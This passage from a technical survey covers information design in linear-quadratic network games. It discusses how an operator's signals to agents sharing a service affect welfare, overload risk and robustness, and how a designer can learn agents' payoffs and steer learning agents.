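On the ring, no agent's reading explains more than a third of the variance of θ, yet the average of any two neighbours' readings is exactly θ. Miyashita and Ui prove more generally that when the designer maximises welfare, the optimal Gaussian signals always reveal the state in combination, even if no single agent knows it. If the agents are interchangeable and share one state, the recommendations to any one agent and its neighbours are enough to work out the state.

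Welfare rises when the agents' loads respond to the state θ, but falls when neighbours respond in the same way at the same time. The designer therefore spreads information about θ across the agents instead of withholding it from all of them.

The result extends partly to other objectives. With a single shared state and any quadratic objective, either it is optimal to tell the agents nothing, or the agents' signals together reveal the state under every optimal Gaussian scheme. Telling them nothing may be optimal for a designer that strongly dislikes swings in the agents' actions, but it is never optimal for one that maximises welfare. When the signals together reveal the state, agents who pool them can undo the scheme, a problem discussed in a later section.

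The other structural question is whether the best signals contain noise, meaning randomness unrelated to the state. When interchangeable agents share one state and get equally informative signals, partial disclosure requires noise. Without it, a Gaussian signal would be θ times some number, and an agent could divide by that number to recover θ. Partial disclosure without noise is possible only if some agents get more informative signals than others or there is more than one state to report on.

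### When each agent has its own state

Suppose the two agents on the shared service run different kinds of jobs, so the service is worth θ_1 to agent 1 and θ_2 to agent 2. Miyashita and Ui show that if these values are not perfectly correlated, full disclosure maximises welfare only when β is zero. This holds for both complements and substitutes. Exactly one pattern of behaviour is optimal, and the signals that produce it contain no noise.

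For example, let θ_1 and θ_2 be independent with variance one, and let β = −1/2. Solving the dual problem for this case gives the last row of the table. Agent 2's load mirrors agent 1's.

| What each agent sees | Agent 1's load | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state | θ_1 | 1.00 |
| Both states | 1.33θ_1 − 0.67θ_2 | 2.22 |
| The best single number | 1.28θ_1 − 0.87θ_2 | 2.39 |

In the last row, agent 1 sees only its recommended load, which mixes the two states. It cannot tell whether a high number means that the service suits its own jobs or that the service does not suit its neighbour's. If it knew both states, it would not give way to its neighbour as much as the recommendation requires. The two agents' numbers together still reveal both states.

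Each agent needs to know about the other's state. An operator that gave each agent only the data relevant to its own jobs would get less than half of the best achievable welfare.

Full disclosure, by contrast, may be nearly as good as the optimum. It yields 93% of the best welfare in this example and 97% if β is −1/5. If the states are almost the same and β is above the threshold for a shared state, the loss should be very small. An operator might reasonably prefer publishing both values to designing a personalised mixture.

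Smolin and Yamashita reach the same conclusion for a wider set of symmetric games, in which an agent's payoff can also depend directly on the others' states. They apply this to a platform that recommends prices to two competing firms, each with its own uncertain demand. The platform maximises a weighted average of consumers' and firms' gains, and its best recommendations are again noise-free mixtures of the two demands.

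In the numerical example, when the platform's objective gives consumers a weight below 11/18, the best recommended prices tend to move together and vary a lot. Just above 11/18, they switch abruptly to moving in opposite directions and vary less. A slight change in the platform's objective can therefore reverse how the prices move relative to each other, even with the same firms and customers. If the platform cares only about consumers, it should tell the firms nothing.

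### Telling some agents everything and the rest nothing

With a shared state, the designer can avoid both noise and mixtures by using targeted disclosure. On a complete network, suppose that k agents learn θ and the rest learn nothing. If β is negative, each informed agent chooses a load of θ/(1 + |β|(k − 1)), and the others stay at their normal load. Welfare is then

(k/2) / (1 + |β|(k − 1))²

which is highest when k = 1/|β| − 1. Smolin and Yamashita prove that when the ideal number in their symmetric games is a whole number no larger than the group, no other signals do better.

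The best number of agents to inform here does not depend on the size of the group. It is one when β is −1/2, as in the running example, and three when β is −1/4. With four agents and β at −1/4, informing three gives welfare of 0.667, while informing all four gives 0.653. The designer could also reach 0.667 by giving each of the four a noisy signal that removes three quarters of the variance.

When the ideal number of agents to inform is not whole, rounding it may reduce welfare very little. At β = −0.3 the ideal number is 2.33, and informing two of four agents achieves 99% of the best possible welfare.

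#### Why the distribution of the state does not matter

As the two-agent example showed, opposite-noise signals can fail when θ is not normally distributed. Targeted disclosure still works because no agent has to interpret a noisy reading. The upper bound on welfare depends on the distribution of θ only through its variance, and in a symmetric game with a shared state, targeted disclosure reaches that bound whenever the ideal number of agents to inform is a whole number. Smolin and Yamashita therefore find that the same policy is then optimal for every prior. An operator could choose how many agents to inform without knowing how often the hardware is slow, but it would still need to know β.

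#### Who gets the information

Targeted disclosure gives identical agents very different payoffs. In the example with β = −1/4, each informed agent earns 0.22 and the uninformed agent earns nothing beyond its normal payoff. On a complete network, total welfare is the same whichever agents are informed.

Both papers that study targeted disclosure suggest choosing the informed agents by lottery. In Smolin and Yamashita's version, the designer holds the draw publicly, then tells the selected agents the state. *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* describes a similar draw among equal-sized groups of agents. The lottery gives every agent the same chance of being informed and leaves total welfare unchanged. But each draw still informs only some agents, so an operator that must treat its customers equally every time would still need noisy signals.

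On other networks, welfare depends heavily on who is informed. In the ring of four with β = −0.3, if the designer informs two agents on opposite sides, neither competes with the other, both set their loads to θ, and welfare is 1.00. This is 96% of the optimum, and it requires no noise and no assumption about the distribution of θ. If the designer informs two adjacent agents instead, welfare is 0.59, which is worse than informing everyone.

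### Showing everyone the same signal

All of these partial schemes require the operator to show different information to different agents, which some designers cannot do. For example, a central bank may have committed to transparency, and an operator may have only one status page.

A public signal removes any uncertainty about what the others will do, since everyone sees the same thing and can work out everyone's response. With a shared state and interchangeable agents, each agent chooses its estimate of θ divided by 1 − βd. Welfare is then proportional to the share of the variance of θ that the signal removes, so a signal that removes half the variance gives half the welfare of full disclosure.

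Full disclosure is always the best public signal for a welfare-maximising designer, even on irregular networks and with private states. A more informative public signal can only increase the variance of each agent's load, and welfare is half the sum of those variances. Morris and Shin's warning about public information does not apply here, because these agents have no private signals.

The advantage of private signals over public ones grows as β falls further below the threshold. In the running example, the best public signal gives 4/9, which is 89% of what private signals can achieve. On the ring of four with βd = −0.6, the best public signal achieves only 75% of what private signals can.

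*On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* includes a case with a very large number of competing firms, each with a negligible effect on the others. Strategic substitutes can be much stronger there without creating more than one equilibrium. Their strength is γ, the amount by which a firm lowers its action when the average action rises by one unit. Full disclosure maximises the firms' joint profit if γ is at most 1. If γ is larger, the designer should inform only a share 1/γ of the firms. When γ is 3, that share is a third, and the best public signal achieves 75% of the maximum. When γ is 9, the best public signal achieves only 36%.

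When agents share a state and β is above the network's threshold, full disclosure is the best policy, so a public signal works as well as private ones. The operator therefore has no reason to build personalised dashboards.

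## What information can and cannot change about safety

An operator may care less about welfare than about keeping the service running. It might want a lower total load, smaller swings in that load, or agents that do not all surge at once. Signals can help with swings and surges, but they cannot lower the average load, because when best responses are linear, each agent's average action is the same under every information structure.

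### Why average actions stay the same

The proof takes a few lines. Start from the best response, a_i = E_i[θ_i] + β Σ_j g_ij E_i[a_j], and average both sides over everything the agent might be told. A Bayesian agent's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but on average they equal the average of the thing it is estimating. So the equation becomes

E[a_i] = E[θ_i] + β Σ_j g_ij E[a_j]

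Each agent has one such equation, in which the unknowns are the average actions and the signals no longer appear. As long as β is within its usual limit, the equations have exactly one solution. Miyashita and Ui show that this holds for every information structure, Gaussian or not.

In the running example (two agents, β = −1/2), each agent's average load is two thirds of the average state, so the total load averages four thirds of it. Earlier calculations did not show this because they measured everything from its average. If we measure loads from zero and θ averages 1.5, the total load averages 2. Welfare is highest when the total equals θ, so the agents overuse the service by 0.5 on average. This lowers welfare by 0.125, more than twice the 0.056 that the operator gains by replacing full disclosure with the best signals. A fee of 0.375 per unit of load would remove the average overuse (counting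 the fee as a transfer rather than a loss) without changing how the signals affect the swings.

### A limit on the total load

Suppose the link to the service fails if the total load exceeds 2 units in either direction. A negative load means an agent is lending the service its own machines. The state is normally distributed with a variance of one and, for now, a mean of zero.

Under full disclosure, the total load is 4θ/3, which exceeds the limit when θ is beyond ±1.5, about 13.4% of the time. Under the welfare-optimal signals, the total is θ, and the link fails 4.6% of the time. If the operator tells the agents nothing, both loads stay at zero and the link never fails, but the agents gain nothing from the service.

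If the operator gives the two agents signals with equal and opposite errors of variance v, each agent's action is 2/(3 + v) times its signal. The errors cancel in the total, which is 4θ/(3 + v). The operator can therefore add noise to make the total less sensitive to the state θ without removing its response entirely.

| Variance of the opposite errors | Total load | Welfare | Chance of breaching the limit |
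|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 1.33θ | 0.44 | 13.4% |
| 1 (welfare-optimal) | θ | 0.50 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.80θ | 0.48 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.67θ | 0.44 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.50θ | 0.38 | 0.006% |

With an error variance of 3, welfare is the same as under full disclosure, but the link fails about a fiftieth as often. No other signals give higher welfare for the same variance of the total load, T. Welfare here is Cov(T, θ) − Var(T)/2, which for a given Var(T) is highest when T moves in exact proportion to θ.

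These results depend on the average total being well inside the limit. If θ averages 1.5, the total averages 2 whatever signals the agents receive. Full disclosure and the welfare-optimal signals then both push the total above +2 half the time, while telling the agents nothing holds it at exactly 2, with no margin. If θ averages 2, the total averages 2.67 and the ranking reverses. The total exceeds the limit every time if the agents are told nothing, 75% of the time under the welfare-optimal signals and 69% of the time under full disclosure. An operator in this position needs a fee or a cap, because changing the signals cannot lower the average total.

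### Agreement, volatility and silence

Some safety aims, such as agreement among agents, are quadratic, so they fit the method exactly. Sezer and colleagues measure disagreement as the sum of the agents' squared distances from the average action. They suggest using this measure for electricity customers whose consumption should not vary too much and for teams of autonomous vehicles. They prove that telling the agents nothing always minimises disagreement.

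Keeping agents in agreement does not always require silence. When interchangeable agents share one state, they choose identical actions under any public signal, just as they do under silence, so the operator can publish θ without causing disagreement. When the agents have different states, the operator has to give up some welfare to get more agreement. In the earlier example with two independent states, disagreement on this measure is 1 if each agent sees only its own state, 4 if both see both states, and about 4.6 under the signals that maximise welfare.

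Sezer and colleagues also study a designer that puts weight λ on agreement and 1 − λ on welfare. For equally competing agents with a shared state, they show that full disclosure is the best public signal if λ is below (1 − h)/(2 − h), where h is the size of β. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The threshold is one third at h = 1/2, with payoffs scaled to twice the size used here. In their numerical examples, where four agents have different states, personalised partial signals beat both full disclosure and silence at every weight between 0 and 1.

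Volatility can mean two things. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (2024) uses it for the sum of the variances of individual actions, which is closely tied to welfare in these games. An operator worried about an overload cares about the variance of the total. These measures can move in opposite directions. When the operator switches from full disclosure to the welfare-optimal opposite-noise signals, the sum of the individual variances rises from 0.89 to 1, while the variance of the total falls from 1.78 to 1. An operator that monitored its customers one at a time would think the service had become less stable.

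Knowing how large the swings could get can also be useful. Miyashita and Ui report that Bergemann, Heumann and Morris found in 2015 that the signals which maximise aggregate volatility in symmetric games contain no noise. For the two agents, the worst case is full disclosure. Adding their obedience conditions gives Var(T) = Cov(T, θ) + Cov(a_1, a_2). The first term is at most the standard deviation of T, and the second is at most a quarter of Var(T), so the standard deviation of T cannot exceed 4/3. This bound covers every information structure, so it holds even if the operator doesn't know what its customers have been told.

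Miyashita and Ui give a test for when a designer should tell the agents nothing, starting with the case where all agents share one state. The designer first uses the obedience conditions to rewrite its objective in terms of the variances and covariances of the actions alone. Telling the agents nothing is optimal exactly when no pattern of actions makes the rewritten objective positive. The same test works when each agent has its own state, provided the objective does not link one agent's action to another agent's state.

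For example, suppose the operator maximises welfare minus κ times the variance of the total load, minus w times disagreement. If each of the two loads has a variance of one, the score is 1 − 4κ when they move together and 1 − 2w when they move in opposite directions. Telling the agents nothing is therefore optimal only if κ is at least 1/4 *and* w is at least 1/2. If w is below 1/2, the operator should tell the agents something however heavily it penalises swings in the total, because they can respond to the information with loads that offset each other and leave the total on the link unchanged.

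### Why a hard limit is not quadratic

A quadratic penalty grows smoothly with the size of a swing, but a link fails abruptly at its limit. If the limit is 2 in either direction, a total of 1.99 does no damage and a total of 2.01 brings the service down. The chance of failure therefore depends on the whole distribution of the total, not just its variance. For a total with mean zero and variance one, that chance is zero if the total is always +1 or −1, 4.6% if it is normally distributed, and almost 25% for some other distributions. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, rules out anything above 25%.

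If each failure is catastrophic and reduces welfare by 100, the welfare-optimal signals gain 0.5 but lose 4.6 to failures, which makes them far worse than silence. The signals with an error variance of 5 gain 0.38 and lose less than 0.01, so they are still better than silence. The original program cannot make this comparison, because the loss from failures is not a weighted sum of variances and covariances.

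The operator can approximately limit the chance of failure by assuming that the state and the signals are normal. The total is then normal too, so capping its variance also caps the chance of failure. Limiting that chance to 1% requires a standard deviation of at most 0.78. The variance cap is a linear constraint, which the semidefinite program can handle, and the best signals that meet it still deliver 95% of the maximum welfare. However, if the real state has fatter tails than a normal distribution, the 1% figure is wrong.

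The operator also loses the guarantee that Gaussian signals are good enough. In a different scheme, for a state θ that averages zero, agent 2 learns nothing. Agent 1 sees the exact value of θ when it is between −1.57 and 1.57, and otherwise sees only "high" or "low". When agent 1 sees "high", θ averages just under 2, so agent 1 chooses a load just under 2. The link never fails, and welfare is 0.49, or 98% of the maximum. No informative Gaussian signals can rule out failure, because a normally distributed total load always has some chance of exceeding any limit.

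Aiming only to make failures less frequent can also be dangerous, because it can replace frequent overloads, many of them small, with rare large ones. Suppose θ again averages 1.5, and the operator tells agent 1 only whether θ is in its top 5% and tells agent 2 nothing. The total is then 1.89 most of the time. It exceeds the limit only 5% of the time, a tenth as often as under full disclosure, but when it does, it reaches 4.06, twice what the link can carry. The average total is still 2.

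Changing the designer's objective does not affect how the agents respond, so information still cannot change their average actions, and there is still only one equilibrium. However, the semidefinite program is no longer an exact method, and its test for optimality no longer applies. The results about the agents can also fail if a link failure harms the agents themselves or if their loads have limits, because their best responses are then no longer linear. For example, when θ averages zero, a single agent that cannot choose a load below zero will choose zero if it is uninformed. If it is informed, it chooses θ when θ is positive and zero otherwise, so information raises its average load from zero to 0.40.

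### When agents choose yes or no

Yes-or-no choices are the extreme case of a non-linear response, and with them a designer can change the average response substantially. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, the judge convicts nobody without evidence, 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals whether they are guilty, and 60% under the investigation that is best for the prosecutor.

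The judge's average belief in guilt is 0.3 in all three cases. In the last one, the judge assigns a probability of 1/2 to the guilt of 60% of defendants and is certain that the rest are innocent, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The conviction rate changes because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when the belief reaches one half. The rate cannot exceed 60%, since every conviction needs a belief of at least one half and the average must stay at 0.3. If the judge instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also explain that the prosecutor can benefit because the judge's action is not linear in beliefs.

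*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) studies a case with many agents, in which drivers choose between two parallel roads. Road 1 takes 2 units of time plus the share of drivers on it. Road 2 takes 9/5 plus its own share, plus or minus a random delay x with equal probability. With no information, 2/5 of the drivers take road 1. If all the drivers learn the delay, the share on road 1 varies with it but still averages 2/5. The average travel time is 2.4 in both cases.

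A planner minimising total travel time would put 9/20 of the drivers on road 1 on average, with more there when road 2 is slow. Private route recommendations can achieve this if x is at least 3/5. A recommendation to take road 1 is more common when road 2 is slow, so receiving one is evidence that road 2 is slow. Drivers therefore follow it even though road 1 is slower than road 2 on average under this plan. If x is too small, the evidence is too weak and some drivers would switch.

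At x = 4/5, the largest delay in the example, average travel time falls only from 2.4 to about 2.32. Still, Ambrogio and colleagues show that private signals can shift average behaviour in a congestion problem similar to the shared service, even though travel times are linear. Unlike in the shared service, each driver must choose one road or the other, and a driver who strictly prefers the recommended road cannot increase their use of it.

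### More than one equilibrium

Signals can shift average behaviour when agents make yes-or-no choices, but the designer may not be able to predict the result. If those choices are strategic complements, the game may have several equilibria, and agents who follow the recommendations in one may ignore them in another. The linear-quadratic games have only one equilibrium, so the designer knows what its signals will lead to.

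Suppose two agents each decide whether to run a safety check. There is a fault with probability 0.2. An agent that runs the check alone gains 1 if there is a fault and loses 2 if there isn't. Either way, an agent that runs the check gets 1 more if the other agent runs it too. The operator knows whether there is a fault and wants both agents to check as often as possible.

If the operator reveals whether there is a fault, both agents check 20% of the time. To get more checks, it could instead recommend the check to both agents whenever there is a fault and half the time when there is not. An agent that gets the recommendation puts the chance of a fault at one third. If it expects the other agent to follow the recommendation, checking is just worthwhile, so the obedience condition holds and both agents check 60% of the time. But if it expects the other to ignore the recommendation, checking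 loses 1 on average. So there is a second equilibrium in which neither agent ever checks, even when there is a fault. An operator that planned for 60% could therefore get no checks at all, which is worse than the 20% it would get by revealing whether there is a fault.

Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, plan for this worst case using a condition called sequential obedience, which they take from Morris, Oyama and Takahashi. The designer invites agents to act in some order, and each agent must be willing to accept even if it expects only the agents invited before it to accept. In the example, the operator could invite both agents to check whenever there is a fault and in slightly under a quarter of other cases, using a random order and not telling them their place in it. Each invited agent then puts the chance of a fault at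 just over one half and thinks it is equally likely to be first or second. These beliefs make checking worthwhile, so both agents check almost 40% of the time. If the operator had to send both agents the same public message, it could guarantee that both check at most just under 30% of the time.

| What the operator does | Both agents check, best equilibrium | Both agents check, worst equilibrium |
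|---|---|---|
| Reveals whether there is a fault | 20% | 20% |
| Recommends checks, relying on obedience | 60% | 0% |
| Sends a cautious public message | just under 30% | just under 30% |
| Invites the agents in random order | just under 40% | just under 40% |

For a class of games like this one, Farhadi and Chli prove that under the best robust policy, either everyone acts or nobody does in each state. The designer ranks the states by score and picks a cut-off, with a lottery in at most one state. In their simulations of vaccination and technology adoption, designs that assumed the best equilibrium overestimated the welfare that cautious agents would produce. In their model, every agent affects every other, and they leave networks with local links to future work.

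*On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, addresses the same problem with a method based on agents' beliefs about one another's beliefs. It applies the method to find the best signals for an investment game in which the worst equilibrium prevails. *Informational Puts* (2024) also addresses the problem, but considers a designer that can keep releasing public information while the agents act. What the designer would announce if the agents strayed from the intended path can affect what they do now, but only if they believe it would actually make that announcement.

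## When the designer misjudges the agents' payoffs

Miyashita and Ui's program takes the interaction strength β as given, but a real operator would have to estimate it.

In the running example, if the agents know the true β and only the operator is mistaken, withholding information by mistake loses much more welfare than disclosing it by mistake. If the operator builds opposite-noise signals for β = −1/2 but β is really 0, welfare is 1/2 instead of the 1 that full disclosure would give, a loss of 0.50. If the operator publishes θ because it thinks β is 0 but β is really −1/2, welfare is 4/9 instead of the achievable 1/2, a loss of about 0.06. An operator that considered only these two values of β should therefore publish θ unless it was more than 90% sure that β was −1/2.

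This does not hold in general, because if β could also be −0.9, disclosing by mistake can reduce welfare more than the opposite mistake. The table gives welfare for each combination of the operator's assumed β and the true β.

| Signals the operator uses | True β = −0.9 | True β = −0.5 | True β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite noise, built for β = −0.9 | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Opposite noise, built for β = −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
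| Full disclosure, best for β = 0 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The operator loses 1.11 if it publishes θ when β is really −0.9, and 0.94 if it designs signals for β = −0.9 when β is really 0.

The signals built for β = −1/2 give the same welfare for every β, because each agent expects a load of zero from its neighbour and β multiplies that expected load. Telling only agent 1 the value also gives a welfare of 1/2 for every β, because agent 2 stays at its normal load.

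### Planning for the worst payoffs

An operator that knows only a range for β could choose the signals with the best worst-case result. If β may be anything from −1/2 to 0, those are the signals built for −1/2. They guarantee 0.50, which is the most that any signals can achieve when β is −1/2, so no others can guarantee more. Full disclosure guarantees 0.44. Choosing the signals built for −1/2 over full disclosure therefore raises the guarantee by 0.06 but loses 0.50 if β turns out to be 0, which is a poor trade unless the bad case is likely or very harmful.

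Sezer and Eksin (2023), in *Robust Social Welfare Maximization via Information Design in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games*, formulate worst-case planning as an optimization problem for any number of agents. They collect the payoff coefficients in a matrix H, whose diagonal entries set how fast each agent's own penalty grows and whose other entries set how strongly the agents affect one another. The designer knows a nominal matrix, perhaps from past data. Each true coefficient differs from its nominal value by an unknown amount v_ij times a known scale s_ij. The vector of unknown amounts in each agent's condition can point in any direction, but its length is at most ρ, so the possible coefficients fill an ellipsoid around the nominal ones.

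The difficulty is obedience. A recommendation that is a best response under one set of payoffs is usually not a best response under another. If the obedience condition had to hold exactly for two different values of β, the covariance between the agents' loads would have to be zero, as it is under the signals built for −1/2. If the diagonal coefficients were uncertain too, the variance of each load would also have to be zero, and the designer could tell the agents nothing. Sezer and Eksin therefore let each obedience condition fail by up to a tolerance α. Writing X_ij for the covariance between actions i and j, their program for n agents is:

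- maximise t
- subject to: nominal welfare − [n²ρ/(2n − 1)] √(Σ (s_ij X_ij)²) ≥ t
- subject to: |nominal obedience error of agent i| + ρ √(Σ (s_ij X_ij)²) ≤ α for every agent i, where the sum covers the coefficients in agent i's row and column
- and subject to X being part of a valid covariance matrix that contains the known covariances of the states.

The square roots account for an infinite number of possible payoffs. An unknown vector of length at most ρ can change a weighted sum by at most ρ times the length of the vector of weights. Constraints of this kind fit in a semidefinite program, which a standard solver can still solve. The solution only approximates the answer to the original problem, because agents that know their own payoffs may not follow the recommendations exactly.

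Sezer and Eksin solve one example with five agents whose actions are complements. The nominal coefficients are 5 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, which corresponds to β = 1/5. Each agent has its own state, with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with every other state. Sezer and Eksin set α to 0.1 and vary ρ from 0.7 to 3.4 and the diagonal scale from 0.03 to 0.12. Across these ranges, the best signals disclose part of the state, but they move towards no disclosure and welfare falls as ρ or the diagonal scale rises. Sezer and Eksin suggest that when payoffs are highly uncertain, a designer may do better to disclose nothing than to risk misleading the agents.

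The example supports that advice only weakly. First, it hardly tests mistakes about β. The scale for the interaction coefficients stays at 0.001, so they can move by at most about 0.3%, while the diagonal coefficients can move by up to 8%. Second, the fixed tolerance causes much of the move towards silence. The obedience constraints limit each action's variance to α divided by the product of ρ and the diagonal scale. At the highest uncertainty that limit is about 0.25, but under full disclosure each action has a variance of 1.5. Without the tolerance, full disclosure would still score about 6.2 at the highest uncertainty, after subtracting the program's worst-case penalty. It scores 10 at the nominal payoffs, and silence scores zero.

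Another, more general objection to silence is that agents are not misled by the designer's errors about their payoffs if they know those payoffs and interpret their signals correctly. Whatever β is, no choice of signals leaves any agent worse off than silence would. Uncertainty about payoffs may therefore lead a welfare-maximising designer to choose different signals, but it gives the designer no reason to stay silent. The case for silence is stronger if the designer has another goal, such as a low chance of overload.

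The published paper and its preprint also define the worst case differently. In the preprint, Sezer and Eksin have the designer choose signals first and then face the worst payoffs. In the published version, the formula fixes the worst payoffs first and then chooses the best signals for them, which gives the designer an advantage it would not have in practice. In the running example, both orders give a guarantee of 1/2 whenever the range of β includes −1/2.

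### Learning payoffs by watching the agents

The operator may be able to measure β instead of guarding against every value. Under full disclosure, each agent in the running example chooses θ/(1 − β), so a short period of publishing θ would reveal β. Loads of two thirds of θ would mean that β is −1/2, and loads equal to θ would mean that β is 0. The operator would lose 0.06 per round during this period if β turned out to be −1/2. The signals built for β = −1/2 protect best against not knowing β, but they would never reveal it, because the agents' loads under those signals are the same for every β.

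This inference works only if the payoffs have the linear-quadratic form and the agents best-respond. An agent that knew about the test might also change its load to get better signals later.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, assume much less. Their designer, which they call a mediator, knows the rules of the game, the probabilities of chance events and its own objective, but not the agents' payoffs. The agents do not have to be in equilibrium, but they must be no-regret learners, meaning that any shortfall between an agent's average payoff and what its best fixed strategy would have earned on average shrinks to zero over many rounds. The designer can pay the agents but cannot fine them. After each round it sees only what happened, not what the agents would have done otherwise.

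To learn an agent's payoffs, the designer offers a bonus for one action and watches whether the agent takes it. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 from its favourite action and 0.4 from another. It keeps to its favourite when the bonus on the other action is 0.2, but switches when the bonus is 0.4. By trying bonuses between these two, the designer finds that the agent switches at 0.3, which is the gap between the two payoffs. The designer tests two bonuses at each step because a learning agent may switch back and forth when a bonus is very close to the gap. When there are several agents, the designer pays the others enough to keep their actions fixed during the test.

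The number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. In games where everyone moves once, the number of rounds also grows with the number of possible combinations of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

A designer cannot infer from behaviour any part of an agent's payoff that depends only on what the others do. If agent 1's load harmed agent 2 even when agent 2 was idle, agent 2 could not reduce that harm by changing its own load, so its choices would be the same with or without it. An operator would need to know about the harm to maximise welfare, though not to predict loads.

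### Steering while still learning

Yorulmaz and Başar's full algorithm learns the agents' payoffs, computes better recommendations and steers the agents towards them in a single run. It aims for the outcome the designer likes best among those in which the agents would follow recommendations without payment. Over T rounds, the gap between what the agents do and what the designer asks of them shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and so does the designer's shortfall from the target outcome. Average payments shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/8). At these rates, halving the gap or the shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds, and halving the average payment takes 256 times as many.

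The payments can be large along the way. When every agent follows its recommendation, each gets a small bonus. If any agent deviates, those that followed get a much larger sum, so that they don't lose out by obeying. For two agents over 100 million rounds, the bonus is 0.1 and the larger sum is 160, while the agents' own payoffs never exceed 1.

The two experiments are small, and their agents were standard learning algorithms, not language models. In the first, two agents choose between hunting a stag together, which pays each 1, and hunting a hare, which pays 0.6 or 0.7. Across 20 runs, the agents soon followed the recommendations, which then improved more slowly. This was an easy case because the designer's target was already an equilibrium and was best for both agents. The second experiment used a simplified two-player poker game. Across 10 runs, after some early fluctuation, both gaps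 and the average payments fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds. The results for both games exclude the rounds spent learning payoffs.

The method also relies on agents treating each test separately. The designer labels every test, and each agent must start learning from scratch under each new label. A language-model agent that remembered earlier tests might not do so, and Yorulmaz and Başar list weakening this assumption as future work.

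### Why payments go beyond information design

A designer who controls only information cannot change an agent's payoff, as a bonus would. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two agents that each decide whether to invest. They prove that in some of these games no signals can steer no-regret learners to the designer's chosen outcome, even with added payments that fade to zero on average.

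For example, suppose that when both agents invest, each gains 2 in a good state and loses 3 in a bad one, and the two states are equally likely. An agent that does not invest gets nothing. If both always invested, each would lose 0.5 per round on average. Whatever the designer told it, a no-regret learner would not keep investing every round, because never investing earns more. The designer would have to pay each agent at least 0.5 per round for as long as it wanted them to keep investing.

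The 2026 result avoids this problem by targeting only outcomes that agents would accept without payment. The designer uses payments to learn the payoffs and move the agents to the target, so the payments can fade out. An operator that cannot pay would have to learn the payoffs from the loads that its signals produce, as in the test with published values of θ.

### When the designer wants a weaker response

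The operator can also misjudge how far its own aims differ from an agent's. Munif and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch*, study this with one sender and one receiver. In terms of the shared service, a single agent sets its load to its best estimate of θ, but the operator wants the load to be kθ. If x is the agent's estimate and θ averages zero, the operator's expected squared miss is

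k² Var(θ) + (1 − 2k) Var(x)

More informative signals raise Var(x), which helps the operator if k, the fraction of the agent's response it wants, is above 1/2 and hurts it if k is below 1/2. The best policy therefore switches abruptly from full disclosure to no disclosure as k falls below 1/2, for example from 0.6 to 0.4.

A small error in k can therefore reverse the policy, but the resulting loss is small. If the true k is 0.45 and the operator discloses everything, its loss is a tenth of the variance of θ, and this loss approaches zero as k approaches 1/2. If the operator wants a load higher or lower by a fixed amount, the best signals do not change, because signals cannot change the agent's average load.

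The switch comes earlier when sending information is costly. Munif and colleagues add a noisy channel and a cost c per unit of signal power, and find that the sender communicates only if c is below (2k − 1) times the ratio of the state's variance to the noise's variance. When that ratio is 2, the limit on c is 1 at k = 0.75 and 0.2 at k = 0.55.

With several states, the sender may disclose some and hide others. In one example, the sender wants the receiver to respond 80% as strongly as it otherwise would to the first state, and 20% as strongly to the second. If the states are independent, the sender reveals the first exactly and hides the second. If they are correlated, the sender reveals a single mixture of the two, from which the receiver also learns something about the second.

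### What a language-model agent is really aiming for

A deployed language-model agent gets its instructions in words. A prompt such as "finish the jobs quickly without wasting money" does not specify how much delay is worth one unit of load, so even if the operator saw the prompt, it could not infer β. The agent's training may also lead it to weigh things the prompt leaves out, such as other users' interests. And the owner can change the prompt or the underlying model without telling the operator.

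To see how much this could matter, suppose the owners' payoffs are those of the running example, with β = −1/2, but the agents may act on different aims.

| What each agent acts on | Its load when the operator publishes θ | Owners' welfare, full disclosure | Owners' welfare, opposite noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner's payoff | 0.67θ | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Its owner's payoff plus half of the other owner's | 0.57θ | 0.49 | 0.50 |
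| Its owner's payoff, leaving out congestion | θ | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Full disclosure is almost ideal if agents care somewhat about each other's owners, but worthless if their aims leave out congestion, because they then respond so strongly to θ that overuse cancels all the gains. Agents that understood congestion but reasoned badly about it could choose the same loads as agents whose aims leave it out.

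In the last case, an operator that inferred β from behaviour would also be wrong. It would see loads equal to θ, infer that β was 0, and expect full disclosure to give welfare of 1 when it gives 0. An agent's behaviour reflects the aims it acts on, which may not be its owner's. The operator would need separate evidence of how much congestion harms the owners, such as how long their jobs take when the service is busy.

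## When agents hold different beliefs or do not best-respond

An operator that knows the agents' payoffs exactly can still mispredict what they will do. Each agent has to estimate the state from its signal, predict its neighbour's load, and choose its own load based on both. We have assumed so far that agents do all of this perfectly.

In the running example (two agents, β = −1/2, a state with variance one), a single formula gives the cost of many mistakes. Suppose the operator sends the opposite-noise signals θ + ε and θ − ε, and each agent multiplies its signal by k. The noise still cancels, so the total load T is 2kθ. Welfare here is the average of θT − T²/2, which works out as

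2k(1 − k)

Welfare is highest, at 1/2, when k = 1/2, the value that correct reasoning produces. The formula also covers full disclosure, with k as the multiple of θ that each agent chooses. Correct reasoning then gives k = 2/3 and welfare of 4/9.

In the table, both agents use the same wrong value for the variance, and each assumes that its neighbour uses it too.

| What both agents do | Welfare, full disclosure | Welfare, opposite noise |
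|---|---|---|
| Reason correctly | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Believe the state's variance is 4 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Believe the state's variance is 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
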